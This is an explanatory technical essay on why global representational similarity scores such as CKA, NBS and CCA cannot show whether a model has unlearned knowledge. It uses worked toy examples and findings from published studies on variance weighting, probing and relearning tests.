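# Why global similarity scores such as CKA cannot show whether a model has lost knowledge

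## Checking for lost knowledge by comparing activations

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) cites the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a reason to do this. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, add copyright and licensing disputes and companies' own rules about data, and note that much work on language models aims instead to remove hazardous knowledge. A common way to check whether the knowledge is gone is to record the model's internal activations before and after unlearning and compare them using a single similarity score, most often centered kernel alignment (CKA). The score is easy to compute, but neither a high nor a low value shows whether the model has lost the knowledge.

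The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. The original model is the model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the model after it. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as this kind of retraining. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so most methods adjust the original model instead, for example by training it to do worse on the forget set. The retrained model is still the standard for judging the result.

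Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as success. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes the aim of a model that never saw the exact data points, which suits privacy requests, from that of a model without any knowledge derivable from them, which suits copyright and safety. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for matching the retrained model and call most of the rest suppression, editing or refusal training.

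### Why wrong answers are not enough

The obvious test is to ask the model about the forget set. If it answers wrongly or refuses, the knowledge may have been removed from the model, or it may be suppressed, meaning it is still there but does not show in the outputs. A model trained to reply "I don't know" can score zero on any measure of overlap with the right answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that this can make it less similar to the retrained model, which may well give partly correct answers.

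Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built a case in which the truth is known in advance. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then unlearned some of those facts while keeping the lower layers frozen. Activations in the frozen layers stayed identical to the original model's, so the facts were still encoded there. He then compared the answers of these models with those of models retrained without the facts. The answers barely separated the two groups, even with reworded questions, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The probability each model gave to the correct city did separate them, because it was far lower in the unlearned models than in models that had never learned the fact. The models were small and every fact was a single word, but that is enough to show that a model can keep a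 fact intact and still answer like one that never learned it.

Researchers therefore examine a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier or decoder trained to read information from them. If a probe can recover the forgotten answer from a hidden layer, that layer still contains information about it. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran probes on image classifiers that had unlearned one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. After one method, which retrains the forgotten class on random labels, the classifier recognised none of that class's images. A probe on its last hidden layer still identified 92.5 percent of them, against 94.0 percent in the original model. The same probe identified 77.4 percent in the retrained model, which had never trained on that class, presumably because the features that separate the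 other nine classes also help separate the tenth. A probe's accuracy on an unlearned model should therefore be compared with its accuracy on the retrained model rather than with zero.

A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and measures how fast the forgotten knowledge returns. If the model relearns it much faster than a model that never had it, that suggests the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put the language model Yi-6B through 100 successive unlearning requests. In one setting, its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 16.8 percent, and brief fine-tuning on that set raised it to 80.8 percent. Some of that recovery could be new learning, since the fine-tuning data contained the answers.

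Similarity scores are appealing largely because they need only a set of inputs to run through both models. Probes need labelled examples of the knowledge being tested, and relearning tests need another round of training.

### From activations to a score

Consider an invented layer with three neurons and four inputs. Inputs A and B are about chemistry, C and D about cookery. A and C are questions, B and D statements. Recording the layer's activations gives an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron:

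| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chemistry, question) | 7 (+2) | 6 (+2) | 3 (+1) |
| B (chemistry, statement) | 7 (+2) | 6 (+2) | 1 (−1) |
| C (cookery, question) | 3 (−2) | 2 (−2) | 3 (+1) |
| D (cookery, statement) | 3 (−2) | 2 (−2) | 1 (−1) |

The figures in brackets are the activations after centering, which subtracts each column's mean (5, 4 and 2 here). This leaves only how each neuron's activation varies across inputs. A neuron's variance is the average of its squared centered values, which is 4 for neuron 1, 4 for neuron 2 and 1 for neuron 3.

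Neurons 1 and 2 rise and fall together, so the three columns contain only two independent patterns. Principal components separate these patterns. They are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first component runs diagonally between the axes of neurons 1 and 2. It separates chemistry from cookery and has a variance of 8. The second is the axis of neuron 3, which separates questions from statements and has a variance of 1. The third is the difference between neurons 1 and 2, which is the same for all four inputs, so its variance is 0.

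Suppose further training changes neuron 2 so that it follows the input's phrasing instead of its topic. Its centered column becomes +2, −2, +2, −2, and neurons 1 and 3 don't change. To measure how similar the two versions of the layer are, we could compare them neuron by neuron, but this works only if the neurons correspond, and in two separately trained networks they generally don't. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues describe two ways around this in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures. One is to align the activation matrices before comparing them. Procrustes distance finds the rotation (reflections allowed) that brings one matrix closest to the other, then measures the difference that remains.

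CKA takes the other way and compares relations between inputs. For each model, multiply the centered rows of two inputs neuron by neuron and add up the products. A large positive result means that the layer treats the two inputs alike, a large negative one that it places them on opposite sides of the average. Doing this for every pair gives a table of input-to-input similarity:

| Pair of inputs | Before the change | After the change |
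|---|---|---|
| Each input with itself | 9 | 9 |
| A and B (same topic) | 7 | −1 |
| C and D (same topic) | 7 | −1 |
| A and C (same phrasing) | −7 | 1 |
| B and D (same phrasing) | −7 | 1 |
| A and D (nothing shared) | −9 | −9 |
| B and C (nothing shared) | −9 | −9 |

Linear CKA measures how well the two tables agree. Multiplying them cell by cell and adding the products gives 592, where each pair counts twice because A with B and B with A are separate cells. The same sum for each table with itself gives 1,040 and 656. CKA is 592 divided by the square root of 1,040 × 656 (about 826), or 0.72. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the tables are identical up to an overall scale.

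Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a tool for comparing networks and usually wrote the linear version in terms of neurons:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

X and Y are the two centered activation matrices. YᵀX is a table with a row for each neuron of Y and a column for each neuron of X. Each cell is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of the two neurons' activations. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared cells. In the example, the non-zero cells of YᵀX are 16, 16, 8 and 4, and their squares add up to 592, the same total as before. The two calculations always give the same result, so the score can be read either as agreement about which inputs resemble each other or as the normalised total squared covariance between one model's neurons and the other's.

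Every such score depends on its comparison inputs, the inputs used to record the two models' activations. If those inputs are four sentences about chemistry and cooking, the score cannot show whether the layer still handles French verbs the same way.

### What the score ignores, and why

Rotating activation space preserves the distances and angles between inputs, so the input-to-input table does not change, and neither does CKA. The same is true of reordering the neurons. Multiplying every activation by the same factor scales the whole table, but the division in CKA cancels the scaling. Adding the same shift to every input's activations does not change CKA either, because centering removes it.

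If we multiply neuron 3 by ten in the layer before the change, no information is lost, because a following layer could divide by ten and carry on as before. Yet the CKA between the stretched and unstretched layers is only 0.20. This stretch is an invertible linear map, meaning a linear recombination of the neurons that another linear step can undo. CKA is not invariant to such maps in general.

Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. An earlier group, led by Maithra Raghu, had argued that a good score should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next layer's weights can absorb it without changing the output. Kornblith and colleagues first objected on practical grounds. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are comparison inputs, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank activation matrix (one with no redundant rows) into any other. A score that ignores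 all such maps would then give every one of these matrices the same value. This can happen in practice, because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than their training set has examples.

Their other objection was that scale matters to networks. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the input directions with the most variance, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns from it. Networks that start from different random weights also develop similar large principal components. A score that discarded scale would not distinguish two networks that agree only on their largest components from two that agree only on their smallest. Linear CKA keeps scale, so it gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance.

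These reasons are good ones for comparing whether two networks organise their inputs in the same way, but they are weaker for testing whether a particular fact can still be recovered. As Raghu argued, if the next layer can undo a change to the activations, it can still read the information in them.

Kornblith and colleagues designed their test of CKA to check whether it could match corresponding layers between networks. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. Linear CKA found the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for linear regression and 15.1 percent for the best of five scores based on canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical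 technique. On Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the gap mostly closed and all the scores did reasonably well. The experiment is convincing evidence that CKA can match layers. It could not show how CKA responds when a network loses one piece of knowledge, because the researchers did not delete anything from the networks.

### Two inferences from the score

In unlearning research the score usually compares the original model with the unlearned one, layer by layer, and it invites two conclusions.

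- High score, so the knowledge is still there.
- Low score, so it is gone.

Xu and colleagues treat a CKA near 1, alongside a second measure, as a sign that lost performance can be restored, and a persistently low CKA as a sign of permanent damage. But they also warn that no single metric can certify durable unlearning.

We can conclude from a high score that the knowledge is still there only if losing it would have lowered the score noticeably. That depends on how much of the variation across the comparison inputs comes from that knowledge. Concluding from a low score that the knowledge is gone assumes that no harmless change could have moved the activations so far, but the stretched neuron above is a counterexample.

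A CKA score also needs a baseline. Suppose the original and the unlearned model have a CKA of 0.95. If the retrained model, which never had the knowledge, also scores 0.95 against the original, the first score is no evidence that the knowledge survived. This is plausible, since Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, develop similar activations in their early layers. Two models can therefore have a high score without having learned from the same data.

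## Why CKA counts high-variance directions most

Rewriting CKA in terms of principal components shows how much more a high-variance direction counts than a low-variance one.

### The score in terms of components

The table of input-to-input similarity is K = XXᵀ for one model and L = YYᵀ for the other. Any such table is a weighted sum of simpler tables, one for each principal component:

K = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

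L = μ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + μ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vector u₁ has length 1 and one entry per input, proportional to that input's position along the first component. The cell of u₁u₁ᵀ for two inputs is the product of their entries. The vector u₁ is an eigenvector of K, and its eigenvalue λ₁ equals the variance along the first component multiplied by the number of inputs. The v's and μ's are the corresponding eigenvectors and eigenvalues of L.

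CKA multiplies K and L cell by cell and adds up the products. For a single pair of simple tables, uuᵀ and vvᵀ, the sum is (u·v)², the squared dot product of the two vectors. Because the activations are centered, this is the squared correlation between the two components across the inputs. It is 1 if the components arrange the inputs in the same way and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Adding up all pairs, each weighted by λᵢμⱼ, gives Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)².

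The denominator needs the same sum for each table with itself. Different components of one model are uncorrelated, so only the squares λᵢ² and μⱼ² remain. The full formula, which Kornblith and colleagues also give, is:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

We can check it on the four sentences about chemistry and cookery. Before the change, the layer's topic component had variance 8 and its phrasing component had variance 1. Multiplying by the number of inputs, four, gives eigenvalues of 32 and 4. After the change, topic had variance 4 and phrasing had variance 5, so the eigenvalues were 16 and 20. The numerator is 32 × 16 + 4 × 20 = 592, and the sums of squares are 1,040 and 656, as before. The number of inputs cancels in the division, so from here on λ and μ can stand for the variances.

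When we compare a layer with itself, each component contributes λᵢ² to the score, where λᵢ is the component's variance. A component with ten times the variance of another therefore has a hundred times the weight. Doubling every activation along a direction quadruples the variance in that direction and multiplies its weight by sixteen.

### Losing one direction of three

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the comparison inputs are 1,000 sentences, each about a different chemical compound. The first neuron varies with sentence length and has a variance of 100. The second varies with tone and has a variance of 10. The third is +1 if the compound is toxic and −1 if it is harmless, with 500 compounds of each kind, so its variance is 1. Length, tone and toxicity are uncorrelated, so each neuron is a principal component.

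Toxicity accounts for 0.9 percent of the total variance (1 of 111), but only about 0.01 percent of the sum of the squared variances (1 of 10,101). Sentence length accounts for 99 percent of that sum.

Now replace the toxicity neuron's activations with random noise of the same variance. Nothing in the layer indicates any longer which compounds are toxic, and a probe on it could only guess. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens to CKA in this situation. The untouched components still match themselves and contribute λᵢ² each. The noise is almost uncorrelated with every original component, so it contributes almost nothing. The denominator stays the same because the variance did not change. If k is the component that turned into noise, then

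CKA ≈ Σ(i≠k) λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

In the example, this is 10,100 / 10,101, or about 0.9999. The approximation is accurate only with a fairly large number of inputs, because random noise correlates slightly with anything in a small sample. With 1,000 inputs, the squared correlation averages about 0.001, which is too small to matter here.

Cloos and colleagues derived the same result for normalized Bures similarity (NBS), a close relative of CKA. Both start from XᵀY, the table of products between the two models' neurons, and from its singular values, which measure how strongly the models vary together along matched directions. CKA squares the singular values before adding them up. NBS adds them up as they are:

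NBS = ‖XᵀY‖_* / √(‖XXᵀ‖_* · ‖YYᵀ‖_*) ≈ Σ(i≠k) λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

The norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values, and the approximation on the right holds when the component is again replaced by noise. NBS therefore falls in proportion to the variance of the lost component, to 110 / 111, or 0.991.

NBS is also the cosine of the angular version of Procrustes distance. Cloos and colleagues turn that angle into a score between 0 and 1:

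Angular Procrustes score = 1 − (2/π) · arccos(NBS)

The arccosine is steep near 1, so a small drop in NBS produces a larger drop in this score, which falls to 0.91 here. For a component with a small share f of the total variance, the score drops by roughly 0.9 × √f.

The table gives the scores when noise replaces each of the three directions in turn. The last column is the mean squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which weights all directions equally.

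| Direction lost to noise | Variance | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Tone | 10 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Toxicity | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Cloos and colleagues checked their formulas on electrode recordings from five studies of monkeys' brains. They replaced one principal component at a time with noise and computed the scores. As predicted, the drop in CKA grew with the square of the component's variance, while the drop in NBS grew linearly. The formulas depend only on the variances of the components, so they should also apply to any language model layer with a similar spread. In the same paper's optimization experiments, random data reached high CKA scores while still missing low-variance components, which is consistent with the formulas.

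We could detect the loss of toxicity from a CKA of 0.9999 only if nothing else in the layer had changed. Suppose unlearning instead leaves toxicity intact and makes the activations of the length neuron 10 percent larger. This harmless change lowers CKA to 0.99985, a larger drop than the loss of toxicity caused.

*POUR* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, recommends CKA partly because it is stable under such mild stretching. It argues that random variation in training, normalization layers and local unlearning updates all stretch neurons slightly, and that a good estimate of similarity should not react to this. The mathematics is correct, and the stability is useful for checking whether two layers have broadly the same structure. But CKA, which hardly changes when a high-variance direction stretches by a tenth, changes even less when a low-variance direction disappears.

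Because high-variance directions count most, CKA can also fall when a layer has lost no information. For example, moving one group of inputs far away from the rest creates a new high-variance direction, which can lower CKA a great deal.

### How other measures weight the same directions

CCA looks for a combination of neurons in each model such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for another pair that is uncorrelated with the pair already found, and so on. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared correlation has the same form as CKA with the eigenvalues taken out:

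Mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p

Here p is the number of neurons in the smaller layer. In the example, two directions survive perfectly and one is lost, so the score is 2/3 no matter which direction is lost.

Two variants of CCA take variance into account. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the largest components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 percent, and runs CCA on those. In the example, length and tone together explain 99.1 percent, so SVCCA discards toxicity before running CCA and returns a perfect 1. With a threshold of 99.5 percent, it would keep toxicity and return 0.67. A researcher who did not know where the fact was could not tell which threshold to choose.

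Projection-weighted CCA keeps every direction but weights each direction's correlation by how strongly the layer's neurons align with that direction. These weights grow roughly with the standard deviation, so they are 10, 3.2 and 1 in the example. The score is about 0.93 if the CCA directions lie along the neurons.

CKA can replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, commonly the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²). Here d is the distance between two inputs' activations, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Large components dominate distances too. In the example, the average squared distance between two sentences is 222, and toxicity contributes 2 of that. A very small bandwidth would give more weight to pairs of sentences that are close in length and tone, where toxicity makes more of a difference. Kornblith and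 colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance and found that the RBF and linear versions of CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments, so choosing the RBF kernel does not by itself solve the problem.

The crudest measure is the cosine between the two models' first principal components, which Xu and colleagues call PCA similarity and report alongside CKA and other measures. As with CKA, they treat a sustained low value as a sign of permanent damage. A high value does not rule out damage, because the cosine ignores every component after the first. In the example, it stays at 1 even if both tone and toxicity turn into noise.

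| Measure | Weight of a direction | Score after toxicity is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of first principal components | Largest component only | 1 |
| SVCCA with a 99 percent threshold | Equal above the threshold, none below | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Variance squared | 0.9999 |
| RBF-kernel CKA | Through distances, so mostly large components | Depends on the bandwidth |
| NBS | Variance | 0.991 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Roughly the standard deviation | About 0.93 |
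| Angular Procrustes score | Variance, on a scale stretched near 1 | 0.91 |
| Mean squared CCA | Equal | 0.67 |

Scores on different scales can't be compared directly. The angular Procrustes score is NBS on another scale, so the two always rank pairs of models in the same order, even though the angular score looks more sensitive. The same arccosine rescaling would turn a CKA of 0.9999 into 0.991 without adding any information. CKA and NBS differ in more than scale because they weight the components differently, so they can rank two models differently by how much each has changed.

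*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compares three similarity measures on two layers that have the same components and differ only in how far the activations spread along each one. The squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences in spread. CCA shows no difference between the layers, provided no component has shrunk to zero. CKA depends on products of the squared spreads, so it depends mainly on the components with the largest spread. When Ding and colleagues deleted components from a language model, starting with the smallest, they had to delete more of them before CKA showed the loss than with either of the other two measures.

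### What sensitivity costs

Weighting all directions equally would make small directions count more, but it would also count differences that come only from random starts. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts, usually perform about equally well even though their small directions differ. Kornblith and colleagues compared such pairs on CIFAR-10. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 neurons, the networks shared only about ten directions, roughly one for each class of image, and these were the directions with the most variance. A measure that counts all 64 directions equally will score the two networks as mostly different. This helps explain why mean squared CCA matched layers between networks correctly only 10.6 percent of the time in the test that linear CKA passed almost perfectly.

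Ding and colleagues saw the same effect in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. They took five pairs of models that differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) and measured the distances between layers. Projection-weighted CCA put layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. Procrustes distance performed between the two. Ding and colleagues suggest that the seed mainly adds noise to unimportant components, which layers of a single network tend to pass on to each other.

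This is compatible with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that CCA matches layers well in Transformers, the family BERT belongs to. Noise from the random seed increases the distance to every layer of the other network, but the closest layer can stay the same. Ding and colleagues also compared distances between networks with distances within a single network, and the noise is visible in that comparison.

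Some of the variation that looks like noise reflects real differences between models. Ding and colleagues took 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning and tested them on sentences unlike their training data, where their accuracy varied widely. Differences in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with projection-weighted CCA distance, 0.55 with Procrustes distance and 0.46 with CKA distance. When the models varied in seed and layer depth instead, and the researchers measured what a probe could read from each layer, CKA did better than projection-weighted CCA, with 0.88 against 0.76 on one language task. The best weighting therefore depends on whether the relevant differences lie in high-variance or low-variance directions, and nobody knows this in advance for a fact they want to delete.

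In unlearning, the amount of seed noise in a sensitive measure also depends on which models one compares. An unlearned model starts from the original model's weights, so the two do not differ by random seed, and a sensitive measure is practical. A retrained model often starts from new random weights, so comparing it with the unlearned model introduces seed noise in the same low-variance directions where a sensitive measure has its advantage. To interpret the distance between them, one would first need to measure how far apart several retrained models are from one another.

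Weighting all directions equally would not solve the problem in a layer of realistic size. Mean squared CCA, which does this, falls to 0.67 in the example because the layer has only three neurons. In a layer of 768 neurons, losing one direction completely would lower it only to 767/768, or 0.9987.

### CKA as an average over readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) offers the best defence of CKA. It shows that the score describes what a later layer could read from the activations, as well as their geometry.

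Take any property of the inputs and write it as a vector z with one value per input, for example +1 for each toxic compound and −1 for each harmless one. A linear readout tries to reproduce z as a weighted sum Xw of the neurons' activations. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w that maximize

(1/M) zᵀXw − (b/2) wᵀw

M is the number of inputs. The left-hand term increases as the readout agrees more with the target, and the right-hand term penalizes large weights, with strength b. The best weights are w = Xᵀz / (bM), which produce the readout XXᵀz / (bM), or Kz up to a constant. The other model's readout of the same property is Lz, also up to a constant. The dot product of the two readouts, zᵀKLz, measures how much they agree.

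Harvey and colleagues then average over many targets. If the target values have unit variance and are uncorrelated from one input to the next, the average of zᵀKLz is the sum of the cell-by-cell products of K and L, which is the numerator of CKA. Normalizing by the corresponding averages for each model with itself gives CKA exactly. CKA is therefore the normalized average agreement between the best linear readouts of the two layers. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, build on the same interpretation for an unnormalized relative of CKA.

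This result counters the complaint that similarity scores are unrelated to what a network can use. It also explains why CKA counts high-variance directions most. A readout needs large weights to read toxicity from a neuron with small activations, and the penalty keeps weights small. If we penalize large outputs instead of large weights, the same derivation yields mean squared CCA. Penalizing both gives a family of scores in between, in which λ/(λ + κ) replaces each component's variance λ. Here κ is the strength of the penalty on weights relative to the penalty on outputs. Kornblith and colleagues had also described this family, but thought the extra setting made it less useful for exploration.

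In the example, the similarity score after the loss of toxicity is 0.67 for κ = 0, 0.88 for κ = 1, 0.992 for κ = 10, and CKA's 0.9999 for a very large κ. The layer and what it lost are the same each time, so the scores differ only because of the assumed penalty for reading a weak signal. A real network may well have large weights on a weak direction, and CKA's assumed penalty would then be wrong for that network.

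The other difficulty is that the score is an average, which can hide the loss of a single readout. When we compare the original three-neuron layer with itself, the agreement is proportional to 10,000 for a readout of sentence length, 100 for tone and 1 for toxicity. Replacing the toxicity neuron with noise reduces the agreement about toxicity to 0, but the total only falls from 10,101 to 10,100. The score correctly shows that readouts agree very well on average, but it doesn't show whether they agree about toxicity. The average also includes every possible way of assigning values to the 1,000 sentences. Most of these assignments are meaningless, and the average doesn't distinguish them from the one that someone wants the model to forget.

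A high enough CKA rules out the complete loss of a direction. By the spectral formula, a layer with no trace of component k can score at most √(1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ²) against the original. For toxicity this maximum is 0.99995, so only a score above that would guarantee that some trace of it survives. A CKA of 0.99 is compatible with the complete loss of any single component whose variance is below about 14 percent of √Σλᵢ². To calculate this maximum for a fact, one must already have found the fact and measured how much variance it occupies.

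Measurement error makes such fine distinctions harder. Xiong and colleagues prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator from a sample of inputs and neurons. Values computed from 200 inputs and from 20,000 may differ because of this bias alone.

Replacing the average with the worst case is of little help for unlearning. Harvey and colleagues give a formula for the target on which two layers' readouts agree least, but if a layer has fewer neurons than inputs, some targets cannot be read from it at all. The minimum agreement is then 0 even when we compare a layer with itself. Procrustes distance is stricter than the average, but its guarantee is still about an average. If the distance between suitably normalized activations is small, the average difference between readouts is also small. The reverse can fail when the difference spreads over many directions.

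*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity without averages, counting two representations as similar only if they contain exactly the same information about the input. This definition correctly treats the layer that lost toxicity information as different from the original, and a layer with one neuron scaled up tenfold as equivalent to it. But it describes only perfect equivalence, and the paper uses graded measures in practice. Kornblith and colleagues had already raised another objection to measuring similarity by shared information. In a network whose every step is invertible, each layer still contains the whole input, so all layers would count as equivalent however differently they arrange it.

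Harvey and colleagues mention the simpler option of fixing the target z in advance and comparing the two layers' readouts of only that property. With z set to toxicity, the agreement falls from its full value to 0, regardless of the direction's variance. This amounts to training a probe on each model.

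## How decisive knowledge can occupy little variance

CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, but a direction's variance does not reflect how later layers use it, and it changes with the inputs chosen for the comparison. CKA can therefore miss the loss of important knowledge in low-variance directions.

### Later weights can amplify a weak signal

A later layer multiplies the activation along each direction by a weight. Suppose one direction in a layer encodes a compound's toxicity, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an output weight of 50. A typical change in toxicity then moves the output by 0.1 × 50 = 5. Suppose another direction encodes sentence length, with a standard deviation of 10 and an output weight of 0.1, so that a typical change in length moves the output by 10 × 0.1 = 1. Toxicity has five times the effect on the output, but length has 10,000 times the variance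 and, because CKA squares the variances, counts 100 million times as much in the score.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy and a hard feature of its inputs equally well, although the hard feature took up much less of the variance. For each feature, the researchers calculated the average difference between activations with the feature present and activations with it absent. By adding or subtracting multiples of this difference, they could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input. The answers about the other feature stayed the same, except after very large changes along the hard feature's direction, and much smaller changes were enough to flip the answers about the hard feature itself. Large weights on that direction would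 explain this, although answers also flip easily if they start close to the decision threshold.

### Few inputs use any one fact

Suppose a direction takes the value a on inputs that involve a certain fact and 0 on all others. If a fraction p of the inputs involve the fact, the mean along this direction is ap and the mean square is a²p, so the variance is

a²p − (ap)² = a²p(1 − p)

If half of the comparison inputs involve the fact, the variance is 0.25a². If only 1 percent do, the variance is 0.0099a², about 25 times smaller. The direction's weight in CKA is then about 640 times smaller. The activation on the relevant inputs is a in both cases, so the fact has the same effect on the model's answers to them.

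Taking the comparison inputs from the forget set increases p, the share of inputs that involve the fact, but this helps only up to p = 0.5, where the direction's variance is largest. At p = 1 the variance is 0. Centering then removes the direction, so unlearning could set the activation along it to 0 on all these inputs without changing CKA. This could happen with a direction that only indicates that a text is about the forgotten topic.

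A forget set can also contain many unrelated facts. If it has 100 questions about 100 different facts, and each fact has its own direction, p is only 1 percent for each fact. Erasing all 100 facts would remove less than a sixth as much of CKA's total weight as erasing one direction that takes the same value a on half of the inputs. In language models, the rows of the activation matrix are often tokens, the words and word pieces that the model processes. This makes p even smaller, because most tokens in a text about a compound have little to do with its toxicity.

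Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute two easy and two hard features. One easy and one hard feature were present in 50 percent of the data, and the other two in 10 percent. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less of the variance in the networks' representations than the common ones of equal difficulty. Part of this gap arises because the test data had the same proportions. A feature present in a fraction p of the data has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. The researchers suggest that training also contributes, because a network gets more updates from common features and learns them earlier, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

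### Training gives equally well learned features unequal variance

Even when two features are equally common, training can give one far more variance. In their main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The network had a separate output for each feature, and by the end of training it identified both perfectly on new data.

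To measure how much variance each feature explained, the researchers used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent. If each feature occupied a single principal component, the easy one would have about 100 times the weight in CKA.

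The first two components separated the inputs only by the easy feature. When the researchers kept just these two, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard feature. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Removing the largest components instead reduced accuracy on the easy feature more than on the hard one. In networks with additional easy features, the hard feature moved to lower-ranked components.

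Cloos and colleagues found signs of a similar arrangement in brains. In one experiment, they optimized data to resemble recordings from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, a decoder was less accurate at identifying the monkey's task from the optimized data than from the recordings. Decoding everything about the task from the recordings took at least several components, so some of the missing information was probably in components with less variance.

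Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute the hard feature, whether a sum is odd, through different intermediate steps. A regression on the final answer misses much of the variance these steps produce. When the researchers counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs, and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. The figure of 5 percent therefore understates how much of the layer's activity serves the hard feature. But spreading variance over several components reduces its weight in CKA. Together,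 ten components with a tenth of the variance each count for only a tenth as much as one component with all of it.

These differences affect comparisons between networks. Both papers use representational similarity analysis (RSA), a relative of CKA that correlates two networks' tables of distances between inputs. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The comparison with the easy-only networks is the closest to unlearning, because the networks differ in whether they can compute the hard feature. However, the networks were trained separately, and nothing was removed from them.

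RSA also made some networks look more different than they were. It sometimes scored networks trained on the same hard features as less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. The 2024 paper reported similar results with cosine distance, which depends less directly on variance.

Features that are harder to learn do not always explain less variance. In transformers, simpler features generally explained more variance just before the output, but in ResNet image classifiers, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, even though the networks learned colour more easily. In small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one. In transformers trained on artificial English sentences, which noun played a given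 role explained more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural, probably because there were many more nouns than the two grammatical numbers. It is therefore risky to assume that an obscure fact explains little variance just because it was hard to learn.

### A few outsized activations in transformers

In many language models, a few neurons have far larger activations than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied how such neurons affect cosine similarity in four early transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet). The cosine of two activation vectors is a sum with one term per neuron, so they could calculate each neuron's contribution. In two layers of XLNet, one neuron out of 768 contributed about 99 percent of the average similarity between random tokens. Removing one neuron also changed which tokens looked alike. In XLNet's last layer,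 the similarities computed without that neuron explained only 2.8 percent of the variance in the original similarities.

A neuron can dominate cosine similarity just because its average is far from 0, and CKA removes that average by centering. But in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dominant neurons also had very high variance, and one to three of them still dominated after centering.

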